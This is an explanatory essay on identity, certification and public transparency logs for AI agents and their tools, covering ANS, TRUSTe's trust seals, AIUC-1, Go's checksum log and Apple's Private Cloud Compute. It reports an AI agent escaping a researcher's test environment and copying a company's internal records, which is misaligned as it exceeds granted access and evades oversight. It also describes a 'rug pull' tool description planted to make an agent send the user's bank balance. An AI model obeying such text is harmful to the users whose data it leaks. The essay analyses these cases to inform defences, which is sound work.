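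Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, makes larger claims in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Sine writes that an AI travel agent must be able to tell an airline's real booking system from an imitation. ANS helps with this only if the agent already knows the airline's correct domain or can check who owns it.

Sine also writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but the log shows only which version the operator declared. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of which software is actually running to future work. TRACE, a separate specification that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, may help because it uses evidence from the computer's hardware.

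In another of Sine's examples, a supplier buys the agent that a company uses to choose suppliers, then nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. An ANS authority would look for a change in the domain's registered owner, but that record might stay the same if the supplier bought the whole business that owned the domain.

ANS defines three levels of checking, which depend on what the other party chooses to verify:

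| Level | What the other party checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The ordinary website certificate |
| Silver | Also a fingerprint of that certificate in the DNS |
| Gold | Also the entry in the public log |

Bronze is therefore the check that any careful HTTPS client already makes. Silver and Gold need DNSSEC, which only about 7% of domains have. For the rest, software can still look up the log entry, but it can't complete a Silver or Gold check as the draft defines it.

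The names are confusing too, because the draft and GoDaddy define them differently and neither definition measures how safe an agent is. In the draft, "Gold" describes how thoroughly somebody checked an agent. Courtney's *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, GoDaddy's own explanation, describes Bronze, Silver and Gold badges that reflect how strongly the owner's identity has been validated.

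### Who runs it, and who checks it

GoDaddy launched an early production version of the Agent Name Service (ANS) on 31 October 2025. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, adopted it on 10 November 2026 with support from eleven organisations. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) reports that GoDaddy holds three of the five seats on the project's steering committee. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

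Courtney and colleagues left fees to a later paper, so it is unclear whether ANS will stay cheap. GoDaddy has a commercial interest in a system that gives every agent a domain-based name, although an operator can put many agents under a domain it already owns.

CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes DNSid, a narrower rival to ANS from the domain company Identity Digital. With DNSid, an agent's owner publishes a single signed DNS record. CircleID illustrates the need for such systems with an incident at WorkOS, which sells login software. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment copied records from one of WorkOS's internal tools. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher came forward.

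A credential would have identified the owner if the agent had presented one. An escaped agent might not present one, so WorkOS would also have needed to refuse requests without a credential. Few companies can refuse those requests while hardly any agents have credentials.

Let's Encrypt avoided this bootstrapping problem because browsers already trusted IdenTrust, which vouched for it. ANS can't do the same because industry rules forbid public CAs from putting names beginning with `ans://` in website certificates, so other companies must set up their software to trust the private CA. Until many do, an operator who registers gets little beyond an ordinary website certificate, which Let's Encrypt already provides free.

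### Secure settings by default

Hosting companies brought HTTPS to site owners who had never thought about it. For agents, the closest equivalents are the cloud platforms that run them and the development kits, or ready-made software, that programmers use to build them.

The easiest way to set up an agent today is often insecure. NIST observes that giving an agent a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and that many people run agents on their own computers with all of the user's access rights. It concludes that for consumers the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path".

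Each new version of an agent needs its own ANS registration, and ANS has a kit that reduces this to a single command. At 15 minutes each, registering 200 updates a year by hand would take a developer 50 hours, or $2,500 at $50 an hour. Frequent registration also adds to the issuer's workload. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for each authority, enough for 168,000 agents with weekly updates. ANS allows any number of authorities to share the work.

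But a kit that developers have to seek out is more like Certbot than like a host that encrypts every customer's site. In April 2026, Courtney and colleagues still listed integration with cloud platforms and popular kits such as LangChain and CrewAI as future work. Rudra wrote in November that platforms had to add the ANS check themselves. Cloudflare and Salesforce support the project, but that commits them to much less than switching the standard on for every customer would.

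Even without ANS, a platform could give each new agent its own identity, a key that expires within hours and read-only permission, and make the developer ask for anything more. NIST reports that many vendors are building systems to manage agents' identities and permissions. A more useful figure would be the share of new agents that get these protections by default, but nobody seems to have published it.

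### Would a better ranking help?

Directories have begun to display credentials, but none of the main ones appears to rank agents or tools by security. The directory run by AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can verify an agent's ANS identity. GoDaddy (2025) announced a marketplace where people can find "ANS-verified" agents. Among the big assistants, Claude doesn't recommend tool servers from outside Anthropic's directory, but the reviews for that directory aren't security audits.

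ANS could eventually supply a ranking. Courtney and colleagues want independent services to calculate a score for each agent, and a directory could sort its results by that score. A stricter website certificate would raise the identity part of an agent's score, and evidence of a security audit would raise another part. Such a ranking would favour companies that can afford audits over careful hobbyists, and its reliability would depend on the quality of the audits.

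Placement could matter much more for agents than it did for websites. Google's HTTPS signal might have moved a page up one place in a list of ten, where people could still see the others. An assistant often picks one tool without showing its user a list. Suppose five equally good currency converters each get 20% of an assistant's requests. If the assistant starts using credentials to break ties and only two of the converters have them, those two will each get 50% and the other three will get nothing.

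Dishonest operators would have just as much reason to get the credential, and perhaps more, because an unknown company can't rely on its name the way a well-known bank can.

### When dishonest sites wanted the badge

Online trust seals had this problem in the 2000s. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy.

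Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites against the two organisations' membership lists. He got data on the sites' behaviour from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, and scanned them for spyware.

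| Group | Sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if

*P*(seal | trustworthy) > *P*(seal | untrustworthy),

that is, if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. For TRUSTe, the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have the seal.

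Neither popularity nor the type of domain explained the result. The difference also remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, so TRUSTe's members having complicated sites with more to test doesn't seem to explain it either. BBBOnLine's better result is less certain, because it is based on three bad sites. At the rate for sites without its seal, we'd expect about seven, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time.

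Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests included things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as spyware and large amounts of email, so a site could obey every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study is therefore a poor test of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules, but a better one of whether visitors were right to feel safer when they saw the seal.

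TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the seal could still be misleading if enough bad sites applied and most of them earned it.

TRUSTe had weak incentives to keep them out. It charged members up to $7,999 a year, and as Edelman (2006) pointed out, certifiers of this kind earned nothing by rejecting an applicant. It relied mostly on sites' self-assessments and users' complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman cites one count of two revocations in ten years.

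The seal also seems to have got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so these figures assume their behaviour didn't change. Respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit.

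BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it had a backlog and had issued only 631 privacy seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants. Careful checking by people may be too slow and expensive to cover the many small operators.

### Certificates for agents, with insurance

In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification meant to cover more than an agent's identity. It has more than 50 requirements, covering risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside auditor examines the evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter.

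There are some signs of uptake. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for accounting firms, announced in May that it had obtained the certificate. Sensiba lists itself and five other firms as auditors in the scheme, but auditors earn fees from it, so their interest is weak evidence of demand. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, though it also contributes to the standard and so isn't disinterested. According to the anonymous site agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, the voice company ElevenLabs became AIUC's first insurance customer in February 2026. The number of certified agents is unclear.

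Zeltser mainly worries that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm.

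Their argument has some force, because insuring an agent gives AIUC a financial reason to certify carefully. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent, and a claim would cost it $1 million. If the chance of a claim is 1%, AIUC expects to pay $10,000 and makes a profit. If the chance is 5%, it expects to pay $50,000 and should turn the agent away. TRUSTe had no such reason, since it told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. But AIUC has no such reason either when a company buys only the certificate, and it doesn't pay for harms the policy excludes.

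Agent schemes share TRUSTe's weaknesses to different degrees:

| Scheme | Evidence behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ANS registration | Control of a domain | People may take "verified" to mean "safe" |
| Compliance claims attached to an ANS registration | Statements or documents that the operator supplies | No system yet for accrediting those who issue them |
| "Verified" label in Anthropic's directory | Human review of each tool | Developers can change tools afterwards |
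| AIUC-1 | Yearly audit and quarterly tests | The company pays, picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit |

ANS registration leaves less room for lax judgement than TRUSTe's seal did, because the check that an applicant controls the domain is automated. But the way companies advertise it could mislead people. GoDaddy says ANS helps keep people "safe from rogue AI agents", but anyone who owns a domain can register a rogue agent.

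AIUC-1 tests more of what buyers care about, but Zeltser advises them to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. Buyers can learn little about a company's purchasing agent from a certificate for its customer service agent, even if both use the same model.

### Guidance and binding rules

No US rule yet requires agents to meet a security standard the way M-15-13 required federal websites to use HTTPS, and NIST's work on agents is voluntary. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme in February 2026 to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. The programme began with requests for comments and a plan to meet companies about barriers to adoption. NIST has also drafted guidance on protecting access tokens and plans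 to publish more on agents' identity.

A government can make a voluntary standard compulsory for anyone who wants its contracts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions. That influence was a forecast, and no government appears to require a particular agent credential from its suppliers yet.

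A purchasing rule might have wider effects than the HTTPS order, which covered only federal sites. A company that gave its agents separate identities and short-lived keys to win a federal contract would probably sell much the same product to its other customers, because maintaining two versions costs more. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a demand for "secure agents", because the government could test for these features.

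The EU AI Act is binding, but it was written before agents became common and has no separate rules for them. Article 50 requires companies to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. The airline's agent can satisfy this duty by telling Maria that she is talking to an AI, without proving anything to another machine. Courtney and colleagues read too much into the article and NIST's request for comments when they cite them as a sign that regulators are moving towards compulsory, verifiable identity for agents.

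Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose.

These powers apply to a fairly small number of companies, as Certificate Transparency did, which should make enforcement easier. But they concern the model, so a small firm that carelessly builds a tool server, or builds an agent that uses another company's model, mostly falls outside this part of the Act.

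### Starting with weak requirements

Courtney and colleagues call the minimum for ANS registration "intentionally low", and there is a good case for keeping it low. If nearly every operator can meet the requirement in a few minutes, operators will set up the automation, each agent will have a name that others can block, and it will become clear which checks fail when they should pass. Requiring a security audit from the start would keep out most small developers, leaving too few registered agents to make checking worthwhile for receiving systems.

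The risk is that the minimum requirement never rises. Many domains, for example, still have DMARC policies that specify no action against emails that fail the check. Chrome's Certificate Transparency rule was also mild at first, but Google kept extending it.

Expiry dates would make it easier to raise the minimum standard for agents. If every credential lasted 90 days, a new requirement for renewals would reach all registered agents within 90 days of taking effect, but with two-year credentials it could take two years. The industry limits on the lifetime of website certificates don't apply to the private certificates in ANS, so somebody else would have to set a limit for those.

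It isn't clear who could mandate standards for agents. ANS lets any organisation become a registration authority, and Courtney and colleagues leave creating a body to govern these authorities, like the CA/Browser Forum, for the future. If one authority began to demand more, operators could move to a laxer one. Browser makers stopped CAs from competing this way by threatening to remove them from root stores. Agent hosts and large websites could do the same to registration authorities, but they would first have to start checking the credentials.

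## Could public logs make agents accountable?

A company that issues credentials to agents could give one to the wrong operator, just as CAs issued certificates to the wrong people. The Agent Name Service (ANS) therefore records every registration in a public log. Companies could also log the versions of their tools, software and AI models, the permissions and safety documents they publish, the incidents their agents cause, and even each action an agent takes. Software versions are the easiest to log, because several public logs already record them. The hardest are actions, because a public record of what Maria's agent does would show strangers what she buys and reads.

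### Checking software before it runs

Programmers who use Go, a programming language from Google, usually build their programs partly from modules, packages of code that other people publish. Whoever controls the site that stores a module could give one programmer harmful code and everyone else the normal version. To prevent this, Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed a public log of module hashes, the Go checksum database. The Go project has used it by default since version 1.13. When a programmer adds a module, the go command, which downloads modules and builds programs, does the following:

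1. It looks for the module's version in the project's own list of hashes. If the version is there, the command compares the hashes and doesn't need the log.
2. Otherwise, it asks the log for the hash. If nobody has requested that version before, the log's server downloads the module and adds its hash.
3. It checks the proof that the entry is in the log, and that the log still contains everything it did last time.
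4. It hashes the code it has downloaded and compares the result with the entry.
5. If they match, it adds the hash to the project's list and builds the program.

If a check fails or the log has no answer, the build stops. Otherwise, an attacker could get harmful code accepted just by blocking access to the log. Companies have to list their private modules as exceptions.

Module authors didn't have to do anything, much like website owners under Certificate Transparency. In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda considers this far more practical than asking authors to manage signing keys.

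The check only confirms that a download is correct, which Cox and Valsorda define as "the same code everyone else downloads". That code could still be malicious. Valsorda describes an attacker who published a harmful imitation of BoltDB, a database module, and then replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version. Anyone who then reviewed the module on GitHub saw the harmless code, but programmers who installed it still got the harmful version, because its hash was the one in the log.

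Sigstore, a free signing service, keeps a log of who signed which software and, for many packages, which automated system built it. The main Python package index has adopted it, and so has NVIDIA's catalogue of AI models, so the approach can be used for more than ordinary programs.

These records can be accurate even when the package they describe is malware. In June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Unit 42, a security research team. Red Hat's own system had built the packages, so the signed records of where they came from were valid. Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack on the AsyncAPI project in July.

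A log can still shorten such an attack. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes software that alerts a package's maintainers when someone signs a release in their name. If the Red Hat downloads were spread evenly over the week, removing the packages within two hours would have limited the total to about 950 downloads.

### Checking software that runs elsewhere

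The go command can hash a module because it downloads the whole thing. A tool server runs on its publisher's computers, so an agent host sees only the tool's description and its answers. Apple had the same problem when it started sending iPhone users' more demanding AI requests to its data centres, since a phone couldn't tell what software would read them there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes its solution:

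1. Apple records hashes of all the servers' software in a public, append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. Each server's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded.
3. The phone compares the statement with the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with logged software can read it.

Outsiders can check which software is running more easily than they can work out what it does. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that Apple has released only part of the source code, and that researchers can't rebuild the programs from source to compare them with Apple's. In their experiments, Apple's system accepted a token two to five times, although it was meant for a single request. The system also skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. These gaps affect who can use the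 service more than who can read the requests, but the researchers had to experiment on the live system to find them.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, for work that includes "agentic tool-use". The expanded system may be the closest thing in use to a public log of agent software, although Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

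### A tool that changes after approval

Suppose Maria adds a currency converter to her agent. Its description says it converts an amount from one currency to another. The publisher puts this description, whose hash is A, in a public log. Maria approves the tool, and her agent host stores hash A. Three months later, the publisher adds a sentence instructing the agent to first read the user's latest bank statement and send the balance with the request. Maria never looks at the description again, but the AI model reads it and may follow the new instruction.

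Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool's description changes after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool descriptions, notes that hosts typically don't recheck a tool's full description after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, reports that hosts don't alert users when a description changes.

A host that hashed the description before each use would get a new hash, B, and could pause the tool. It needs only its own copy of hash A to do this. With a public log, the host can also find out whether the publisher made the change openly:

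| What the server uses | Hashes in the log | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Old description | A | The description hasn't changed |
| New description | A and B | The publisher has made the change public |
| New description | Only A | Someone has bypassed the log, so the host should refuse the tool |
| Old description, new code | A | Nothing |

Even if the log contains both hashes, the host can't tell from them whether the new version is harmful. The hash changes just as completely when a publisher adds support for the Icelandic króna as when it adds a request for bank statements. Somebody has to read both versions. Maria is a poor choice because, if she uses 40 tools and each one changes once a month, she'll have to make more than one decision a day.

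The host could instead review each change once for all its users. A large host could do this with a private list of approved hashes. A public log would be more useful to small hosts that can't afford reviewers, and to independent researchers, who could compare old and new descriptions even if they weren't customers at the time.

In the last row, the publisher changes only the server's code, for example to keep a copy of everything Maria sends. To detect this, the host would need signed statements from the server's hardware, as in Apple's system, along with a log of the code.

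### Which agent logs exist?

ANS, which is in early production, has the most developed log made specifically for agents, but it records only the versions that operators declare. The open MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, doesn't appear to offer proofs that old entries are unchanged. No major agent host seems to check tool descriptions against a public log.

The IETF has finished a general standard that agent logs could use. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, known as SCITT. A company signs a statement about something such as a program, a shipment of parts or an agent's action. A separate service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which anyone who later relies on the statement can check.

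Proposals to apply these techniques to agents are much less advanced:

| Proposal | What it would record | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* | Actions with serious consequences | Individual draft from April, due to expire in October unless renewed |
| Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* | What an agent did, for whom and under which policy | Individual draft from June |
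| IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) | Agents' conversations | Draft from February |
| *Right to History* (2026) | Actions on a user's own computer | Research proposal |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) | Actions during long tasks, with proofs on a blockchain | Research proposal |

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of drafts isn't evidence that companies intend to use them. In February, *Right to History* stated that nobody had yet applied this kind of log to agents' actions at the operating-system level.

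### Who would notice a bad entry?

Google spotted Symantec's certificate for google.com because Google knew it hadn't asked for one. Some agent records have an equally obvious reader, but others don't:

| Type of entry | Who could recognise a bad one | What they would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The owner of the domain | Registrations they didn't request |
| Version of a tool, program or model | The publisher, or a security reviewer | Forged releases, or harmful changes |
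| Permissions and safety documents | Customers and researchers | Missing or altered claims |
| Incident | Victims, if they know an agent was involved | False or missing reports |
| Action | The user and the business on the other side | Purchases or messages they don't recognise |

An owner can search a log of credentials for its name, as with certificates. The airline could watch the ANS log for its own domain, though it would also have to search for lookalikes.

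Publishers can do the same for software. The site transparency.dev, which covers these logs, recommends notifying authors of new releases because they can best tell whether a release is genuine. But a notification doesn't help if the author is the attacker, as with the currency converter. Someone else then has to read the code or the description, and they have less reason to do so than an author checking their own releases.

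Even Go's log depends partly on a volunteer. Andrew Ayer, who found Symantec's CrossCert certificates, has checked since 2020 that Google doesn't show different people different versions of the log. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), Ayer reports that he also rebuilt 2,672 copies of Go's own tools, covering every version since 1.21.0, and that every one matched. An agent log would need someone to do similar checks, probably as a paid job.

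Software could help review the logs. It could easily flag a tool that was previously declared read-only but now requests permission to delete files. Determining whether a new sentence in a tool's description was an attack would be harder.

### Keeping actions private

Maria is the best person to notice a flight she didn't want. To do that, she needs a record that the agent's operator can't alter afterwards, but the record doesn't have to be public. The airline, an insurer or a court might also need parts of it.

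Emirdag proposes giving the records to an independent custodian with no financial interest in how the agent behaves. The operator would sign a record each time its agent moved money, made a contract, used legally protected data or did something else that mattered. Maria's booking would need a record, but reading a travel blog wouldn't. The booking record would contain a hash of the material the agent had been given, so investigators could check whether a saved copy matched it.

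Each record would also have a number, so an auditor would notice if the custodian had records 40 and 42 but not 41. As with linked hashes, though, an action the operator never recorded would leave no gap.

The operator could black out sensitive details before sending a record and leave a SHA-256 hash in their place. On its own, a hash is a weak way to hide anything guessable. There are only a million possible prices from one cent to $10,000, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the one that matches. The usual remedy is a commitment, which mixes in a long random number *r* before hashing the message *m*:

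*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*).

The operator publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* secret. Nobody can test guesses without knowing *r*. In a dispute, the operator reveals both, and anyone can recompute *c* to confirm that the record is the original.

Commitments also take up little space. A host whose agents took 10 million actions a day could combine that day's commitments in a Merkle tree and publish only the 32-byte root. It would need 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, to prove that one booking was in the tree. If it published an entry for each action instead, it would add two-thirds as many entries a day as all Certificate Transparency logs did in 2022.

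| Arrangement | Who can read Maria's actions | How the operator could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | Everyone | Leave actions out |
| Private log, open to auditors | The operator and auditors | Leave actions out, or rewrite the log before an audit |
| Log held by a custodian | The operator, the custodian and those they show | Leave actions out |
| Private records with public commitments | The operator and those it shows | Leave actions out, or claim to have lost *r* |

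An operator with something to hide could claim to have lost *r*. If Maria had her own copy of *r* and the record, she could prove what happened without the operator's help. She would have to store them safely, though, and most people would leave that to an app. Commitments seem the best choice for ordinary consumers because they let outsiders detect later changes without giving anyone new access to what people do. A bank might prefer a custodian, because its regulator will want to read the records anyway.

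None of these arrangements is common yet, and many products don't even give users a detailed record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that 10 of 30 leading agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, while 12 offered no monitoring or only told users when they reached a usage limit.

### Identifying agents without tracking people

Records from different companies are hard to connect unless they identify the same agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to help governments and others understand what agents are doing. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as one session with a chatbot. An identifier could lead to information about the system's safety certifications, or to someone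 who could shut it down.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which cites Chan's later work, proposes that overseers be able to trace a harmful result through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. If Maria's agent hired a travel agent that bought a stolen ticket, investigators could find out which of the two agents had ignored a warning.

The same identifiers could be used to track Maria. If her agent gave one identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a dating site, those companies could combine what they knew about her. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the risks to privacy and of giving too much power to whoever collects the information.

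Giving an agent a new identifier for each session would stop companies from linking its user's visits. The issuer could keep a private list connecting the identifiers to the user's account, and investigators could then ask the issuer for the user's name, perhaps with a court order. But a thief who stole the list, or a government that demanded all of it, could reconstruct everything the agent had done.

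Apple's system hides more from the issuer. It uses blind signatures, which let a phone prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. An agent credential built this way would protect Maria well, but investigators couldn't trace a harmful agent to its user. Such a system is also hard to build correctly. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's tokens contain a value that can show which requests belong together, although Apple gives everything needed to link them only to the server that handles the request.

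A compromise would be to identify the operator openly and the user only when necessary. Until Maria buys a ticket, the airline mostly needs to know whom to complain to and which agent to block, and it doesn't need her name for either.

### What developers publish

Developers could disclose a good deal about their agents without any cryptography. Staufer and colleagues collected what the developers of 30 agents had published by the end of 2025, using 45 fields for each agent. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents.

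| What the developers published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A general safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Business agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. According to the AI Agent Index website, just 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents had published agent-specific safety evaluations.

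A developer may have tested an agent even if the field is empty, because the researchers used only public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index also predates the system cards of 2026, some of which report detailed results on prompt injection.

A log of these documents would make it hard for a developer to weaken a promise unnoticed, because anyone could compare the old and new versions. The researchers did something similar by archiving every web page they cited. But missing reports were the bigger problem, and a log can only record reports that exist. A directory could give developers a reason to write them by requiring a safety report before it lists an agent.

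### Reporting incidents

Developers have more reason to hide an incident than a test result, so governments have begun to require reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent leaking Maria's email wouldn't count. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

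These reports go to officials. California's law exempts the reports from public records requests and provides for an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines.

Secrecy makes some sense here, because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers repeat the incident. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends shared incident databases that only vetted people and approved monitoring systems can read. But then outsiders couldn't do what Ayer did with Symantec and find cases that the company's own investigation had missed.

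A commitment could let a company delay publishing a report without letting it change the report in the meantime. Suppose a host learns on 1 March that a flaw let attackers take over its agents. It writes a report for the regulator and publishes a commitment to it that day, then releases the report on 1 June, after fixing the flaw. Anyone could then check the report against the commitment to confirm that it was the one written in March.

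The commitment wouldn't help with an incident that the host never reported. Victims would have to discover it themselves, and they may not know whose agent was responsible. WorkOS didn't know until the researcher came forward.
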